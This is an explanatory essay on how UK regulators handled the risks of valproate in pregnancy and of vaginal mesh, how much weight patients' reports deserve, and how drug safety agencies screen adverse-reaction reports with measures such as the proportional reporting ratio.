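Doctors had good reasons to hesitate over valproate. The women who took it had epilepsy, which might itself raise the risk of birth defects, and many took other epilepsy drugs as well. If, for example, major defects affected 2% of all babies, 4% of those whose mothers had untreated epilepsy, and 10% of those exposed to valproate, the exposed babies would have five times the risk of babies overall but 2.5 times the risk of babies whose mothers had untreated epilepsy. The second comparison is fairer, but it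 requires a large group of women with epilepsy who take no drugs or a different drug, and early studies had few such women. A 1988 *Lancet* editorial complained that researchers had not published their main results on valproate and spina bifida in enough detail for anyone to judge them.

Stopping valproate could also be dangerous. Uncontrolled seizures can injure or kill a pregnant woman and harm her baby, and for some women no other drug worked.

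But this uncertainty was a poor reason not to tell women. A woman who knew that the risk was suspected but unproven could have tried another drug before becoming pregnant, or decided to accept the risk. The Review concluded that doctors should have warned women even where there was no alternative, so that they could at least prepare.

### Warnings that stopped at the doctor

Regulators had considered telling patients about this kind of risk and decided against it. In 1973 the committee discussed adding a warning about birth defects to the datasheet for primidone, another epilepsy drug, but worried about causing "fruitless anxiety". Its adverse reactions subcommittee recommended putting the warning in datasheets for doctors and leaving it off package inserts, "so that there would be no danger of patients seeing it". The practice with valproate was the same. In *Valproate banned without the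 pregnancy prevention programme*, the MHRA points out that the information provided with valproate has included a warning since 1974. For the first 20 years that information was for doctors, and the patient leaflet that appeared in 1989 mentioned no specific risks.

The 1994 valproate leaflet was the first to give a number, a 1% chance of spina bifida in babies whose mothers took the drug in early pregnancy. It did not give the usual rate, so readers could not tell that 1% was high, and it did not make clear that the drug contributed to the risk. In 2005, the doctors' version mentioned lower verbal IQ, while the patients' version mentioned that some children might need extra educational support. Keeping the risk from patients probably also reduced reports, because mothers had less reason to suspect the tablets.

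Officials could list the warnings they had issued, but they mostly did not check whether women received them. Charities and patient groups did most of the checking. A third of the women surveyed in 1999 had received no advice about pregnancy. In October 2016, eight months after the launch of an official "toolkit" of leaflets and cards, only 20% of women taking valproate knew the risks. For three years from 2011, the NHS had a performance measure for GPs on counselling women about epilepsy drugs and pregnancy, which it then dropped against the advice of the committee responsible. After that, the share of women who had not received this information rose from about a third to almost half in surveys by the charity Epilepsy Action.

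### The current rules on valproate

Since 2018, women and girls who could become pregnant have normally been able to take valproate only under a pregnancy prevention programme. They must use highly effective contraception, see a specialist every year, and sign a form acknowledging the risks. Even so, one patient group counted about 450 pregnancies between April 2018 and October 2019 in women who took valproate and had not received the warnings.

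The rules on valproate are now stricter. According to the MHRA, no patient under 55, male or female, may start it unless two specialists independently agree that nothing else works or is tolerable, or that there are compelling reasons why the reproductive risks don't apply. Women who already take it need a similar review by two specialists. The MHRA's *Valproate report review and expert advice* says an expert group recommended phasing in the changes to avoid disrupting patients' care. NHS North East London's *Guidance note for the safe prescribing of valproate* (2026), updated in May, applies the rules to GPs and community pharmacists.

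In 2024 the agency also advised men taking valproate and their partners to use contraception, because of a small increase in risk to children whose fathers took the drug around conception. A King's College London study, reported in the GP magazine Pulse, found that mandatory rules had reduced valproate prescribing. Decades of advice had achieved less, but a fall in prescriptions doesn't show how well the patients who stopped are doing on other drugs.

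### Mesh trials counted dry patients

Ulf Ulmsten, a Swedish professor, developed the ready-made tape for stress incontinence that reached the UK in 1998. He sold the rights to Ethicon, a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson, which agreed to pay him $400,000 if other surgeons could repeat his early results. Surgeons at six hospitals, including his own, then did about 20 operations each and reported a high cure rate with few complications. Ulmsten was the lead author of their paper, which described the tape as only a "promising new technique" until larger and longer studies had been done.

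In October 1999 SERNIP, a voluntary body that assessed new procedures for the NHS, classified the tape as suitable for research only. Ethicon challenged the decision. Three months later SERNIP reclassified the tape as safe to use, relying on summaries of conference talks without asking for more data. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS on treatments, replaced SERNIP in April 2000 and did not reopen the question.

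Many surgeons were waiting for a proper trial. In 2002, Karen Ward and Paul Hilton published one comparing the tape with colposuspension, an older, bigger operation that uses stitches to lift the neck of the bladder. Their trial, which Ethicon funded, randomly assigned 344 women to one operation or the other. Women with the tape had a slightly higher cure rate, fewer complications after surgery and a faster recovery. Reviewers suggested in 2003 that some of the difference arose because women with milder incontinence dropped out of the colposuspension group, leaving harder cases in that group. The researchers later published results at two and five years.

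The trial was a reasonable way to test whether the tape stopped leaks, but it was too small to rule out rare disabling harm. Each group had roughly 172 women. If one woman in 100 developed permanent severe pain, there would be about an 18% chance (0.99 to the power of 172) of seeing no cases in a group that size. The most likely number of cases would be one or two, which anyone could put down to bad luck. Even this calculation assumes that the pain began before the follow-up ended and that somebody asked about it.

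Official figures often missed these harms because nobody asked about them. Women told the Review that researchers who followed up incontinence surgery asked about continence but not about pain or sex. A woman who no longer leaked but could not sit comfortably or have intercourse would count as a success in such a study. The published research concentrated on short-term surgical results, so doctors who read it had little reason to suspect mesh when a patient came back in pain. They recorded her pain as something else, or did not record it, and the published evidence stayed reassuring.

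The manufacturer knew more than the official figures showed. In an Australian class action, Ethicon's own expert witness conceded that the company had known from the start that its devices could cause chronic pain, which might be "life-altering", and that erosion and pain could begin many years after the operation. Ethicon did not tell surgeons in its instructions until 2015 that pain during intercourse might be permanent.

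### Nobody knew how many women had mesh

Officials also had no reliable count of the women with mesh. NHS hospitals record operations using standard codes, but the tapes did not get their own codes until 2006–07, about eight years after surgeons began using them. Even then, the records counted episodes of care rather than patients and left out private operations. In 2003 NICE had recommended collecting safety data on the tape for ten years or more, preferably in a national registry, but nobody built one. Three surgeons' societies eventually set up voluntary databases, with few or no questions about patients' experience.

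Reports of injuries were no more complete. Manufacturers had to tell the regulator about serious incidents only if they considered the device's performance responsible. John Wilkinson, a former head of devices at the MHRA, conceded that there was "some grey" in how companies could interpret this rule. If a tape was intact and in the right place, but the woman was in pain, a company could decide it had nothing to report.

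The safety evidence for a device might come from a different device. European rules at the time allowed manufacturers to sell a product if they showed that it was equivalent to an existing one. Ethicon's application for its polypropylene tape relied partly on ProteGen, a polyester sling that had never been sold in the EU. ProteGen's manufacturer recalled it in 1999 because erosion rates were higher than expected, but the recall did not trigger any reassessment of the tape.

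### One patient a year

One woman told the Review that when she asked her surgeon whether her tape was causing her symptoms, he screamed at her that he fitted "hundreds of these every year" and she was the only one complaining. He may well have been right that no one else at his clinic had complained.

Suppose a surgeon fits 100 tapes a year, and three of those women develop a late, disabling injury (an invented rate). If a third of the injured women return to the same surgeon, the surgeon will see about one a year. The other two may go to a GP who doesn't know they have mesh, to a pain clinic, or to another surgeon because they no longer trust the first.

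To the surgeon, the harm appears to affect 1% of patients, and a change in the rate is very hard to notice. If an average of one injured patient returns each year, none will return in about 37% of years. If the real rate of harm doubled from 3% to 6%, the average would rise to two, but the surgeon would still see one or none in about 41% of years. Because the injuries come late, a woman who returns this year may have had her operation six years ago, so the surgeon can't easily connect her case with last year's.

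If 100 surgeons each injure three women a year, they injure 300 in total, yet each surgeon can honestly say that serious complications are rare. The pattern became visible only when someone put the cases together, and patients did this before the NHS, through support groups such as Sling the Mesh. The harm from valproate was no easier for doctors to spot. A GP with three women on the drug might see one exposed pregnancy every few years, and the child's difficulties would come to light later, perhaps at school.

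### The 2014 verdict on mesh, and the pause

In 2011 the US Food and Drug Administration concluded that serious complications were "NOT rare" when surgeons inserted mesh through the vagina to treat prolapse. The MHRA responded by commissioning a review of the published evidence, which appeared in 2012, and published its own summary in 2014. The MHRA concluded that the benefits of mesh outweighed the risks for incontinence, and for prolapse when surgeons inserted the mesh through the abdomen, but it advised caution over vaginal mesh for prolapse. NICE restricted that use to research in 2017.

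The Review objected that the data behind these judgments did not include outcomes such as pain and sexual dysfunction. The MHRA's conclusion may still have been right, since a full count might have shown that most women with a tape were better off, as many say they are. But nobody can weigh benefits against risks when some of the risks haven't been measured, and the agency expressed more confidence than its evidence allowed.

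In July 2018 the Cumberlege panel recommended a pause in the use of mesh for stress incontinence, and the government agreed at once. The panel relied on women's accounts that had been available to the healthcare system for years, and had no new data. Its conditions for lifting the pause included a national database of every operation and rules limiting the work to trained surgeons who operated regularly. Powis and McLean, two senior NHS medical directors, put the pause into effect with a letter that also covered vaginal mesh for prolapse. Surgeons could still use mesh in exceptional cases, under close supervision.

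Many specialists thought the pause was a mistake. The British Society of Urogynaecology's statement *Vaginal Mesh* (2018) "strongly opposes" it and points to the women already on waiting lists. Some women told the panel that they wanted the operation to resume. Apart from erosion, the older operations can cause the same kinds of injury as mesh. They also require a longer hospital stay, and by 2018 a generation of surgeons had never learned to do them. The pause therefore had disadvantages for patients, and without complication rates nobody could calculate whether its benefits outweighed them. The Review was also guessing when it suggested that following NICE's 2003 advice would have spared hundreds or perhaps thousands of women, because it had no complication rate either.

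The pause was still in force in 2026. According to NHS England's *Pelvic Organ Prolapse and Stress Urinary Incontinence Registry (POPSUI)*, data from the new registry will help to show that hospitals meet some of the conditions for ending it. A May 2026 BSUG notice states that hospitals are legally required to submit data on their operations to the registry. The British Association of Urological Surgeons (BAUS) warns that units that do not may face restrictions on this surgery and may delay the end of the pause. NICE's *July 2026 exceptional surveillance of urinary incontinence and pelvic organ prolapse* (2026) kept the existing limits on mesh and noted that hospitals still vary in how they report outcomes.

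The registry will also need to include the questions that earlier studies left out. When the panel reported in 2020, no validated questionnaire existed for patients with mesh complications. According to Parallel Parliament's *Surgical Mesh Implants*, a record of ministers' answers to MPs, the health department has commissioned a £1.56 million study to develop questionnaires for patients who have surgery for prolapse, incontinence or mesh complications. The department plans to add them to the registry in the longer term.

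## When does a personal report deserve weight, and when does it mislead?

A registry that asks patients about pain will collect thousands of personal accounts, and someone will have to decide how much they prove. The Independent Medicines and Medical Devices Safety Review argued that patients are often the first to know when a treatment has gone wrong, and that their experience "must no longer be considered anecdotal and weighted least" among the kinds of medical evidence. *We need to change the hierarchy of evidence-based medicine* (Sibley, 2020) quotes this with approval and calls for NHS staff who work on patient experience to have their own tools for analysing complaints and feedback.

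Whether the Review was right depends on what the patient is reporting. A woman who writes to a regulator about her mesh may be claiming several things: that she is in constant pain, that the pain began after the operation, that the mesh caused it, and that many other women have the same injury. She knows better than anyone whether she is in pain, and she is a good witness to when it started. She usually can't tell from her own case whether the mesh is to blame, and she can't tell how common the injury is. Doctors who dismissed such women's pain as "all in your head" were rejecting the claim the women were best placed to make.

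### What evidence rankings are for

Supporters of evidence-based medicine want doctors to choose treatments based on research rather than habit or authority, and many of them rank research by type. A typical ranking that Harbour and Miller published in 2001 puts randomised trials first. Studies that compare exposed and unexposed people without randomising them, such as Isabel Gal's study of hormone pregnancy tests, come second. Case reports and case series come third, and expert opinion comes last.

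Case reports rank low as evidence because they have no comparison group. Even studies that have one can mislead. In the late 1980s, several case-control studies suggested that hormone replacement therapy (HRT) might halve the risk of heart disease, and many doctors prescribed it for this. Trials reported in the early 2000s showed no protection. Rawlins (2013) explains in *What Constitutes Credible Evidence of Effectiveness?* that the women who took HRT were probably better off and healthier to begin with. A doctor who relied on stories of individual women doing well on HRT would have made the same mistake, with less evidence to correct it.

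Vandenbroucke (2001), in *In Defense of Case Reports and Case Series*, accepts all this, but points out that the rankings are only for the final evaluation of a treatment whose value isn't obvious. They were never a guide to discovering new problems, and trials are bad at that. The trial of mesh tape, with about 172 women in each group, was too small to rule out a harm that affects one patient in 100. Researchers have to treat 300 patients to have a 95% chance of seeing such a harm even once. Almost every harm also occurs in people who never took the drug, so Rawlins thinks researchers may need ten or twenty times as many patients to be sure the harm isn't a coincidence. Most trials have a few hundred or a few thousand patients and last for months, while patients may take the drug for life.

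Freemantle and Irs went further than the rankings in a 2008 editorial, which Rawlins (2013) quoted in a talk. They held that only randomised trials give truly reliable evidence on harms. On that view, nobody could have had reliable evidence that valproate harms babies, because no ethical researcher would randomise pregnant women to a drug suspected of causing birth defects.

The Review supported its demand by citing *De Testimonio* (Rawlins, 2008), a lecture Rawlins gave while chairman of NICE. In the 1990s he had chaired the Committee on Safety of Medicines, which had handled hormone pregnancy tests. Rawlins called a reliable ranking of evidence "illusory" and wanted decision makers to judge whether each piece of evidence was fit for its purpose. This supports the Review's complaint that officials gave patients' accounts the least weight by default, but it doesn't support treating those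 accounts as better than anecdotes, because Rawlins did not want any type of evidence to have a fixed weight, high or low. In a thesis at the London School of Economics, Blunt makes the related argument that nobody should assess a study in isolation, since its importance depends on what else people know.

### How often early reports turn out to be right

Vandenbroucke describes case reports as highly sensitive but less specific, meaning that they pick up most new problems, along with some that aren't real. The best figure he could find for their accuracy came from a 1982 review of 47 anecdotal reports of drug side effects. Further investigation showed that 35 of them were "clearly correct" (74%, with a confidence interval of roughly 60% to 85%). That is surprisingly good, but doctors had chosen to write up these reports and journals had chosen to publish them, so we shouldn't expect the same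 accuracy from raw complaints.

Regulators and companies have often relied on case reports when withdrawing drugs. *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, which covers withdrawals worldwide between 1953 and 2013, found that case reports were part of the basis for 71% of them. The share fell from 85% in the 1950s to 35% after 2000. These figures don't show how often relying on case reports was justified.

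Some kinds of harm are much easier to notice than others. Vandenbroucke reviewed how doctors discovered workplace poisons and drew a "rule of four" from the review: to notice a harm, a single doctor or agency has to see at least four cases within a fairly short time, of a disease that the exposure makes at least four times as common. Spina bifida after valproate met these conditions, and doctors noticed it first. Valproate's effect on learning and behaviour was much harder to notice, because such problems are common and the children were scattered among different doctors. Mesh injuries were similarly scattered, with perhaps one patient a year returning to each surgeon.

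Case reports can also prolong a mistaken belief. In 1888 Ehrlich described aplastic anaemia, a failure of the bone marrow, in a young pregnant woman, and lists of its causes included pregnancy for the next century. Vandenbroucke and his colleagues eventually questioned this. Doctors had published more cases in pregnant women, but few relative to the number of women who had been pregnant since 1888. Several of the patients had not recovered when the pregnancy ended, or had not relapsed in the next one.

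### What makes a single report strong

For a personal report to deserve weight, the timing has to fit. *Revised World Health Organization (WHO)’s causality assessment of adverse events following immunization* describes the WHO's standard scale, on which assessors call a link "unlikely" if the harm came at an improbable time after the drug. If the timing is reasonable, they call the link "possible" when something else could explain the harm and "probable" when nothing else could.

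A report is stronger still if the harm goes away when the patient stops the drug and returns when she restarts it. Suppose a symptom is present on one day in five for reasons unrelated to a drug. If a patient checks for it on three days with the drug and three without, with long enough gaps between them, the chance that she has the symptom on all three drug days and none of the others is 0.2³ × 0.8³, or about 0.4%. Robinson, the former Patients Association chair, had tested her own pill in much this way before she had to insist that her doctor report it. The main weakness of this test is that a patient who expects a symptom may feel it, so the result is more convincing if she doesn't know whether she is taking the drug or a placebo.

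Doctors can seldom do the whole test of whether a problem starts after the patient takes a drug, improves when she stops, and returns when she restarts. *Magnitude, Preventability, and Determinants of Adverse Drug Reactions Among Hospitalized Obstetric Patients* covers 52 suspected reactions at an Ethiopian hospital in 2025. In 48, the problem appeared after the patient received the drug. It improved after stopping in 22 cases, but in 28 nobody knew whether it had. It returned on restarting in four cases and did not return in six, and there was no information for the other 42. Assessors rated most of the 52 as only "possible" drug reactions.

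Stopping and restarting a treatment to see whether the harm goes away and returns was almost useless as a test for the harms in the Review. Women took hormone pregnancy tests for only a day or two, and a baby's missing limb does not grow back. If a mother took valproate in two pregnancies and both children were affected, that looked like harm returning after a restart, but an inherited condition could also explain it. Surgeons could remove mesh, but the operation was difficult and often left some behind, and injured nerves might not recover. Pain that continued after removal was therefore not evidence that the mesh hadn't caused it.

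A report of a rare harm is stronger evidence than a report of a common one. Suppose 100,000 people start a drug in the same month. If one person in 100 normally gets a certain symptom each month, about 1,000 of them will get it by coincidence. If the symptom normally affects one person in a million each month, the expected number of coincidences is 0.1, and the chance of two or more is about 0.5%. Two reports of the rare symptom are therefore stronger evidence against the drug than several hundred reports of the common one. This is why the harm from thalidomide could be recognised from a small number of babies with a very unusual pattern of limb defects. Rawlins, in *Case reports*, notes that the first indication came in a letter to the *Lancet*. By contrast, the families who blamed hormone pregnancy tests reported many different conditions, most of which were already familiar to doctors.

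A known mechanism helps, though it is weaker evidence than it seems, because a determined researcher can think of a mechanism for almost anything.

In a few situations one report can settle whether a product caused an injury. Aronson and Hauben (2006), in *Anecdotes that provide definitive evidence*, describe four:

- The injury is made of the drug. A kidney stone that consists mainly of triamterene, a drug that makes patients pass more urine, could not have formed without it. A stone with only a trace of triamterene doesn't count, since the drug may have settled on a stone that was already there.
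- The injury is in a place, or has a pattern, that only the drug explains, such as tissue damage where a chemotherapy drug has leaked out of a vein.
- A test on the patient reproduces the injury. Doctors can put the drug on two patches of skin, shine ultraviolet light on one of them, and do the same with a drug-free substance for comparison.
- The patient has an infection, and the same organism turns up in the batch of medicine.

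Aronson and Hauben, one of whom worked for the drug company Pfizer, added that even in these cases, it takes a formal study to find out how often the harm happens.

Mesh fits their list better than the two drugs do. When mesh has worn through the wall of the vagina, a doctor can see it and doesn't need statistics to identify it. Chronic pain without visible erosion is harder to attribute. So some of the women had close to conclusive evidence of what caused their injuries, even though nobody had any idea how common such injuries were.

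### Reports discounted because of who made them

Many women told the Review that their doctors had not weighed their evidence at all. The Review criticised the "wholly unacceptable labelling" of symptoms as normal or as women's problems. The barrister Michael Mansfield went to see a consultant with his partner, Yvette Greenway, who had mesh injuries. He remembered the consultant putting her symptoms down to the periods that women have in their lives, and was so taken aback that he didn't challenge him. Some parents of children harmed by valproate said that clinicians who did not recognise the condition had accused them of abuse. A former GP with mesh complications, who accepted that the operation works for most women, thought her colleagues had an unconscious bias against middle-aged women in chronic pain.

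Testimonial injustice, as the philosopher Miranda Fricker defines it, occurs when prejudice leads a listener to give a speaker less credibility than she deserves. Hermeneutical injustice, her term for a separate problem, occurs when people lack the shared concepts to make sense of an experience, as women did before anyone had the idea of sexual harassment. Carel and Kidd (2014), in *Epistemic injustice in healthcare*, apply both ideas to patients. They argue that health professionals often assume that people are confused, emotional or unreliable simply because they are ill. Professionals may ignore what a patient says, listen without considering it, judge it too inarticulate to be useful, or treat her as a source of data without involving her in interpreting it. Carel saw a doctor stitch a woman after childbirth without anaesthetic. When the woman told him that it really hurt, he answered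 that she didn't need anaesthetic because he was nearly finished.

Carel and Kidd want doctors to treat patients' accounts as relevant where they are relevant, not to believe everything patients say. They also describe patients who fake illness and whom doctors believe for too long.

Testimonial injustice occurs when a listener gives a report too little weight because of prejudice. The Review has good evidence that doctors gave women's reports too little weight. Women in severe pain got no examination or referral, though a doctor can investigate pain without believing that mesh caused it. The evidence of prejudice is weaker, because almost all the patients who gave the Review their accounts were women, so the panel could not compare their treatment with that of men who had similar complaints. Some doctors may have dismissed the women because complications seemed rare in their own clinics,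 and would have dismissed men too. But remarks about the menopause and "that time of life" are hard to explain unless the patient's sex played a part.

Prejudice against patients explains much less of the delay over hormone pregnancy tests, because the evidence the committee discounted between 1967 and 1975 came from Gal, a doctor, and then from its own study. Hermeneutical injustice fits valproate better, since mothers and GPs had no name for the pattern they were seeing until geneticists described it.

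The best-developed criticism of these ideas comes from psychiatry. Kious, Lewis and Kim (2023), in *Epistemic injustice and the psychiatrist*, object that writers who accuse psychiatrists of injustice generalise from a few cases without evidence that those cases are typical, and that an honest mistake is not a moral wrong. They also think doctors sometimes owe patients scepticism. If a depressed patient denies having attempted suicide, but has marks around his neck and a nearly toxic level of paracetamol in his blood, a good psychiatrist won't simply believe him. They worry that doctors who fear seeming unjust will act as if they believe everything patients say.

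The example is good, but it has little bearing on the women with mesh. The psychiatrist doubts this patient because of physical evidence, whereas the women's doctors often hadn't looked for any. Kious and colleagues also limit their argument to psychiatric diagnoses, which can affect a person's reliability. They accept that medicine has well-documented racial and gender biases that doctors should correct. *Epistemic justice is an essential component of good psychiatric care*, a reply to their paper, argues that they refuse to take discrimination against people with mental illness as seriously.

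Another objection is that the doctor may have believed the patient but failed to show it. Cardiff University's *Testimonial injustice in healthcare* calls this a "lack of acknowledgement" and recommends better communication skills rather than efforts to reduce prejudice. This may explain the case of the doctor who was stitching, but it is less plausible for the women with mesh, because a surgeon who privately believed them would have had a reason to report the injury or refer them to a specialist.

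In *Fundamental issues in epistemic injustice in healthcare*, Nielsen, Nordgaard and Henriksen think that researchers should settle basic problems with using Fricker's ideas in medicine before applying them to more illnesses.

### False alarms

Debendox, sold in the United States as Bendectin, combined an antihistamine with vitamin B6 to treat nausea in pregnancy. Women took it in some 30 million pregnancies from the 1950s onwards. Mothers of babies with birth defects sued the manufacturer. American regulators had found no link, but the manufacturer stopped selling the drug in 1983 because of the cost of litigation and insurance. When researchers pooled many large studies, the relative risk of birth defects was about 1. In 2013 the US Food and Drug Administration approved a drug with the same two ingredients.

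About 3% of babies have a major birth defect whatever their mothers take, so among 30 million women who took Debendox, about 900,000 would be expected to have a baby with a serious defect even if the drug had no effect. Hundreds of thousands of women could therefore honestly and accurately report that they had taken Debendox and then had a baby with a serious defect. No single account, however detailed, could have shown whether the drug was harmful. The same is true of the accounts from families who took hormone pregnancy tests such as Primodos. The evidence on Debendox doesn't clear Primodos, since researchers never studied the hormone tests as thoroughly, but it does show that a harmless drug can attract many sincere reports of this kind.

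The other well-known false alarm began in 1998, when Andrew Wakefield and colleagues published a paper in the *Lancet* on 12 children with bowel disease and developmental disorders, mostly autism. For eight of the children, parents or doctors had linked the start of the symptoms to the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine. Tens of thousands of British parents refused the vaccine, and measles cases rose. Rawlins describes the most notable of the studies that tested the idea, in which Liam Smeeth and colleagues compared the vaccination records of almost 1,300 children with developmental disorders with those of nearly 4,500 other children and found no increase in risk from the vaccine.

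Parents' reports linking the MMR vaccine to autism were persuasive because the signs often appeared soon after vaccination. British children get their first MMR dose early in their second year, around the age when many parents first notice signs of autism. Suppose that 600,000 children have the vaccine each year, that 1% are autistic, and that parents of half of these notice the first signs during the second year. That is 3,000 children, or an average of 250 a month, so about 250 families a year would see the first signs within a month after vaccination even if the vaccine had no effect.

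Wakefield's paper had worse faults than a lack of controls. He had taken money from a lawyer who was preparing a case against the vaccine's manufacturers, and he had presented selected children as ordinary consecutive referrals. Few parents could have known about the money or the selection when they decided about the vaccine. The *Lancet* retracted the paper in 2010.

Inquiries are poor evidence of how often such alarms are false, because governments hold them where complaints have already become serious. The Review itself came about because patients had campaigned for years. If patients raised suspicions about 200 products, 20 of the suspicions were correct, and ministers ordered inquiries into three of those 20, each inquiry would find that patients knew first and that officials ignored them. All three findings could be accurate even though 90% of the suspicions were wrong. The Review's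 observation that patients are often the first to know likewise comes from cases where the harm was real.

The Review made a small version of this mistake. It listed other products that people had contacted it about, including hernia mesh, the contraceptive device Essure and cervical cancer vaccination, and took these concerns together as a sign that the healthcare system could not be relied on to identify safety problems promptly. But large studies of the cervical cancer vaccines have not found the serious long-term illnesses that campaigners attributed to them, so at least one item on the list is poor evidence that the system missed safety problems.

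### When to act on a suspicion

A regulator that demands proof will act too late on real harms, but if it acts on every report, it will take away good medicines. A simple rule avoids both mistakes. Let *p* be the probability that the product is harmful, *H* the total harm it will do if so, and *C* the total loss from acting, including the benefits that patients lose. If the regulator does nothing, the expected harm is *p* × *H*. Assuming that acting would prevent the harm, the regulator should act when *p* × *H* is greater than *C*, which means when *p* is greater than *C* / *H*.

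The necessary probability therefore depends on the stakes, and may be far below the 95% that people associate with scientific proof. Austin Bradford Hill, the statistician who did most to establish randomised trials in medicine, made the same point in his 1965 lecture *The Environment and Disease*. He thought that slight evidence could justify restricting a drug for morning sickness, because little harm would follow if the suspicion was wrong, but that interfering with people's smoking or heating required much more evidence. Debendox was a morning sickness drug, and Hill turned out to have underestimated the harm of losing such a drug, as more women went into hospital with severe vomiting after it disappeared.

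Hormone pregnancy tests are an easier case. Suppose, using invented numbers, that in 1967 the committee gave Gal's suspicion only a 5% chance of being right, and that if it was right the tablets would cause two extra serious defects for every 1,000 women who took them. The expected harm would be one serious defect per 10,000 women. To avoid it, those women would have had to wait a little longer or pay for a urine test, and most people would surely agree to that. The numbers would have to be far lower to change the answer.

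Valproate is a harder case, because women with epilepsy needed it. In 1983, doctors suspected that the drug raised the risk of spina bifida to about 1%, and knew nothing reliable about its effects on learning or behaviour. If the usual risk was 0.1% and the suspicion was right, valproate would cause nine extra cases per 1,000 pregnancies. If the committee thought the suspicion had an even chance of being right, the expected number was 4.5. If one woman in ten had no other drug that worked, a ban would have left 100 women per 1,000 with uncontrolled seizures, which can kill both mother and baby. Under these assumptions, a ban would have been wrong.

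The same figures would have justified a warning, because a warning does much less harm than a ban. It can still do some, since a frightened woman may stop her tablets suddenly and have a seizure, so it has to advise her to see her doctor first. *C* also differs from one woman to another. One may have switched easily from another drug in the past, while another may have tried everything else, which the woman and her doctor could know but the committee could not. Once research had shown how many exposed children valproate harmed, *H* became so large that restricting the drug was justified for nearly everyone with an alternative, though still not for women with none.

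The rule leads to the opposite conclusion for the MMR vaccine. Twelve cases with no comparison group did not justify withdrawing it, because withdrawal would have exposed children to measles, which was certain to injure and kill some of them. The suspicion was still serious enough to check, and researchers did.

Checking whether a product is harmful has its own threshold. Suppose that *H* is 100 units of harm, *C* is 10, and the burden of a study that will settle the question is 1. If the regulator isn't acting, the study helps only when the product is harmful, and it then saves 100 − 10 = 90 units. So the study is worth doing when *p* × 90 is greater than 1, which means a probability of harm above about 1%. If the regulator is already restricting the product, the study helps only when the product is harmless, because it removes the restriction's burden of 10 units. It is then worth doing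 if the probability of harm is below 90%.

| Probability that the product is harmful | Best course, on these figures |
|---|---|
| Below about 1% | Keep the reports and watch for more |
| About 1% to 10% | Start a study, with no restriction yet |
| 10% to 90% | Restrict now and study at the same time |
| Above 90% | Restrict, with no need for a further study |

The calculation assumes a quick study that always gets the right answer. Real studies are slow, and people keep using the product in the meantime, which is a reason to restrict the product earlier. In 1969 the committee on hormone pregnancy tests probably faced the situation in the third row. It acted as if it faced the one in the second, and its study took until 1977.

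A few well-documented reports are enough to justify an investigation, particularly if the harm is unusual or came back when the patient restarted the product. A warning needs stronger evidence, such as a cluster of distinctive cases or a controlled comparison whose result chance doesn't easily explain, but it shouldn't have to wait until researchers have ruled out every confounder. A withdrawal needs evidence that the product does more harm than good compared with what patients would use instead, so fairly weak evidence can justify withdrawing a product that nobody needs.

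False alarms also do harm that the rule misses when a regulator considers one product at a time. If doctors receive 50 warnings a year and 45 are false alarms, they will stop reading the warnings. A regulator should count part of that harm in *C* each time it issues a warning, though nobody has a good way to measure it. There is also no agreed way to estimate *p* from reports alone.

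## How do drug safety agencies find a signal in scattered reports?

Drug safety agencies use reports to decide which of many thousands of possible problems deserve a closer look, and then find better evidence about those. They don't usually try to estimate from the reports how likely it is that a drug is harmful. Staff collect the reports, code them in standard terms, remove duplicates, screen the rest statistically, read the reports behind anything unusual, and test any remaining suspicion against other data.

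Statistical screening is the newest of these steps. According to CIOMS (2010), an international council of medical science organisations, interest in it revived in the late 1990s, partly because agencies were receiving more reports. Until then, agencies relied mostly on someone noticing a pattern.

### Most harms never become reports

Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions*, collected 37 studies from 12 countries that compared the drug reactions researchers found through intensive searches with those that reached the reporting scheme. The median share that went unreported was 94%, and the middle half of the estimates ran from 82% to 98%. In general practice, 80% of serious reactions went unreported, compared with 95% of all reactions. In hospitals, 95% of the more serious reactions went unreported.

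Even very distinctive harms go unreported. Toxic epidermal necrolysis is a life-threatening reaction, usually to a drug, in which the skin dies and comes away. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study that found 674 episodes over six years, of which only 4% reached the national reporting scheme. At one Australian centre, by contrast, 71.6% of 81 patients with severe skin reactions had a report.

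The share of cases that go unreported varies too much for anyone to correct for under-reporting by multiplying the number of reports by a fixed factor. If 82% of cases go unreported, 100 reports represent about 560 cases, but if 98% do, they represent 5,000.

### Turning stories into records

Reports arrive in people's own words, so staff have to translate them into terms that a computer can count. Most agencies use MedDRA, a medical dictionary that runs from broad groups, such as eye disorders, down to very specific terms. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) says in its *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX Addendum I* (2017) that screening at the second most detailed level works well, and that staff may combine terms that someone reporting on a single patient could not tell apart.

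The terms staff use to code reports can determine whether anyone notices a harm. Suppose six mothers report that valproate affected their children, and staff code two of the reports as speech delay, two as learning disorder and two as autism. If the screen ignores any term with fewer than three reports, it will miss all six. Combining the three terms would bring the count to six, but someone has to suspect that they belong together, and before 1995 few doctors did.

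Duplicates cause the opposite problem. The patient, her GP and the manufacturer may all report the same case, which can then look like three cases and create a false signal. CIOMS called duplicates a major limitation of these databases and noted that the methods for finding them were imperfect. Deleting suspected duplicates can also remove real cases, because two women of the same age may have the same reaction to the same drug.

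### Comparing shares of reports

The agency doesn't know how many people took each drug, so it compares the drug's reports with the reports about other drugs. If a reaction makes up a much larger share of one drug's reports than of everyone else's, that is disproportionality. The calculation needs four counts:

| | Reports of this reaction | Reports of other reactions |
|---|---|---|
| This drug | a | b |
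| All other drugs | c | d |

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) is the reaction's share of this drug's reports divided by its share of all other drugs' reports. The reporting odds ratio (ROR) does the same with odds:

PRR = [a / (a + b)] / [c / (c + d)]

ROR = (a × d) / (b × c)

The statistician Andy Grieve, in *Applied Bayesian Approaches in Safety and Pharmacovigilance*, works through the case of rifabutin, an antibiotic, and uveitis, an inflammation inside the eye:

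| | Uveitis | Other reactions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rifabutin | 41 | 14 | 55 |
| All other drugs | 754 | 591,958 | 592,712 |

Uveitis made up 41 of the 55 rifabutin reports (74.5%) and 754 of the 592,712 reports on other drugs (0.127%). Dividing 74.5% by 0.127% gives a PRR of 586. The ROR is (41 × 591,958) / (14 × 754), or about 2,300. The two measures are close when a reaction is a small part of a drug's reports, but here it is three-quarters of them. Both figures describe what people reported, not how much rifabutin multiplies the risk of uveitis.

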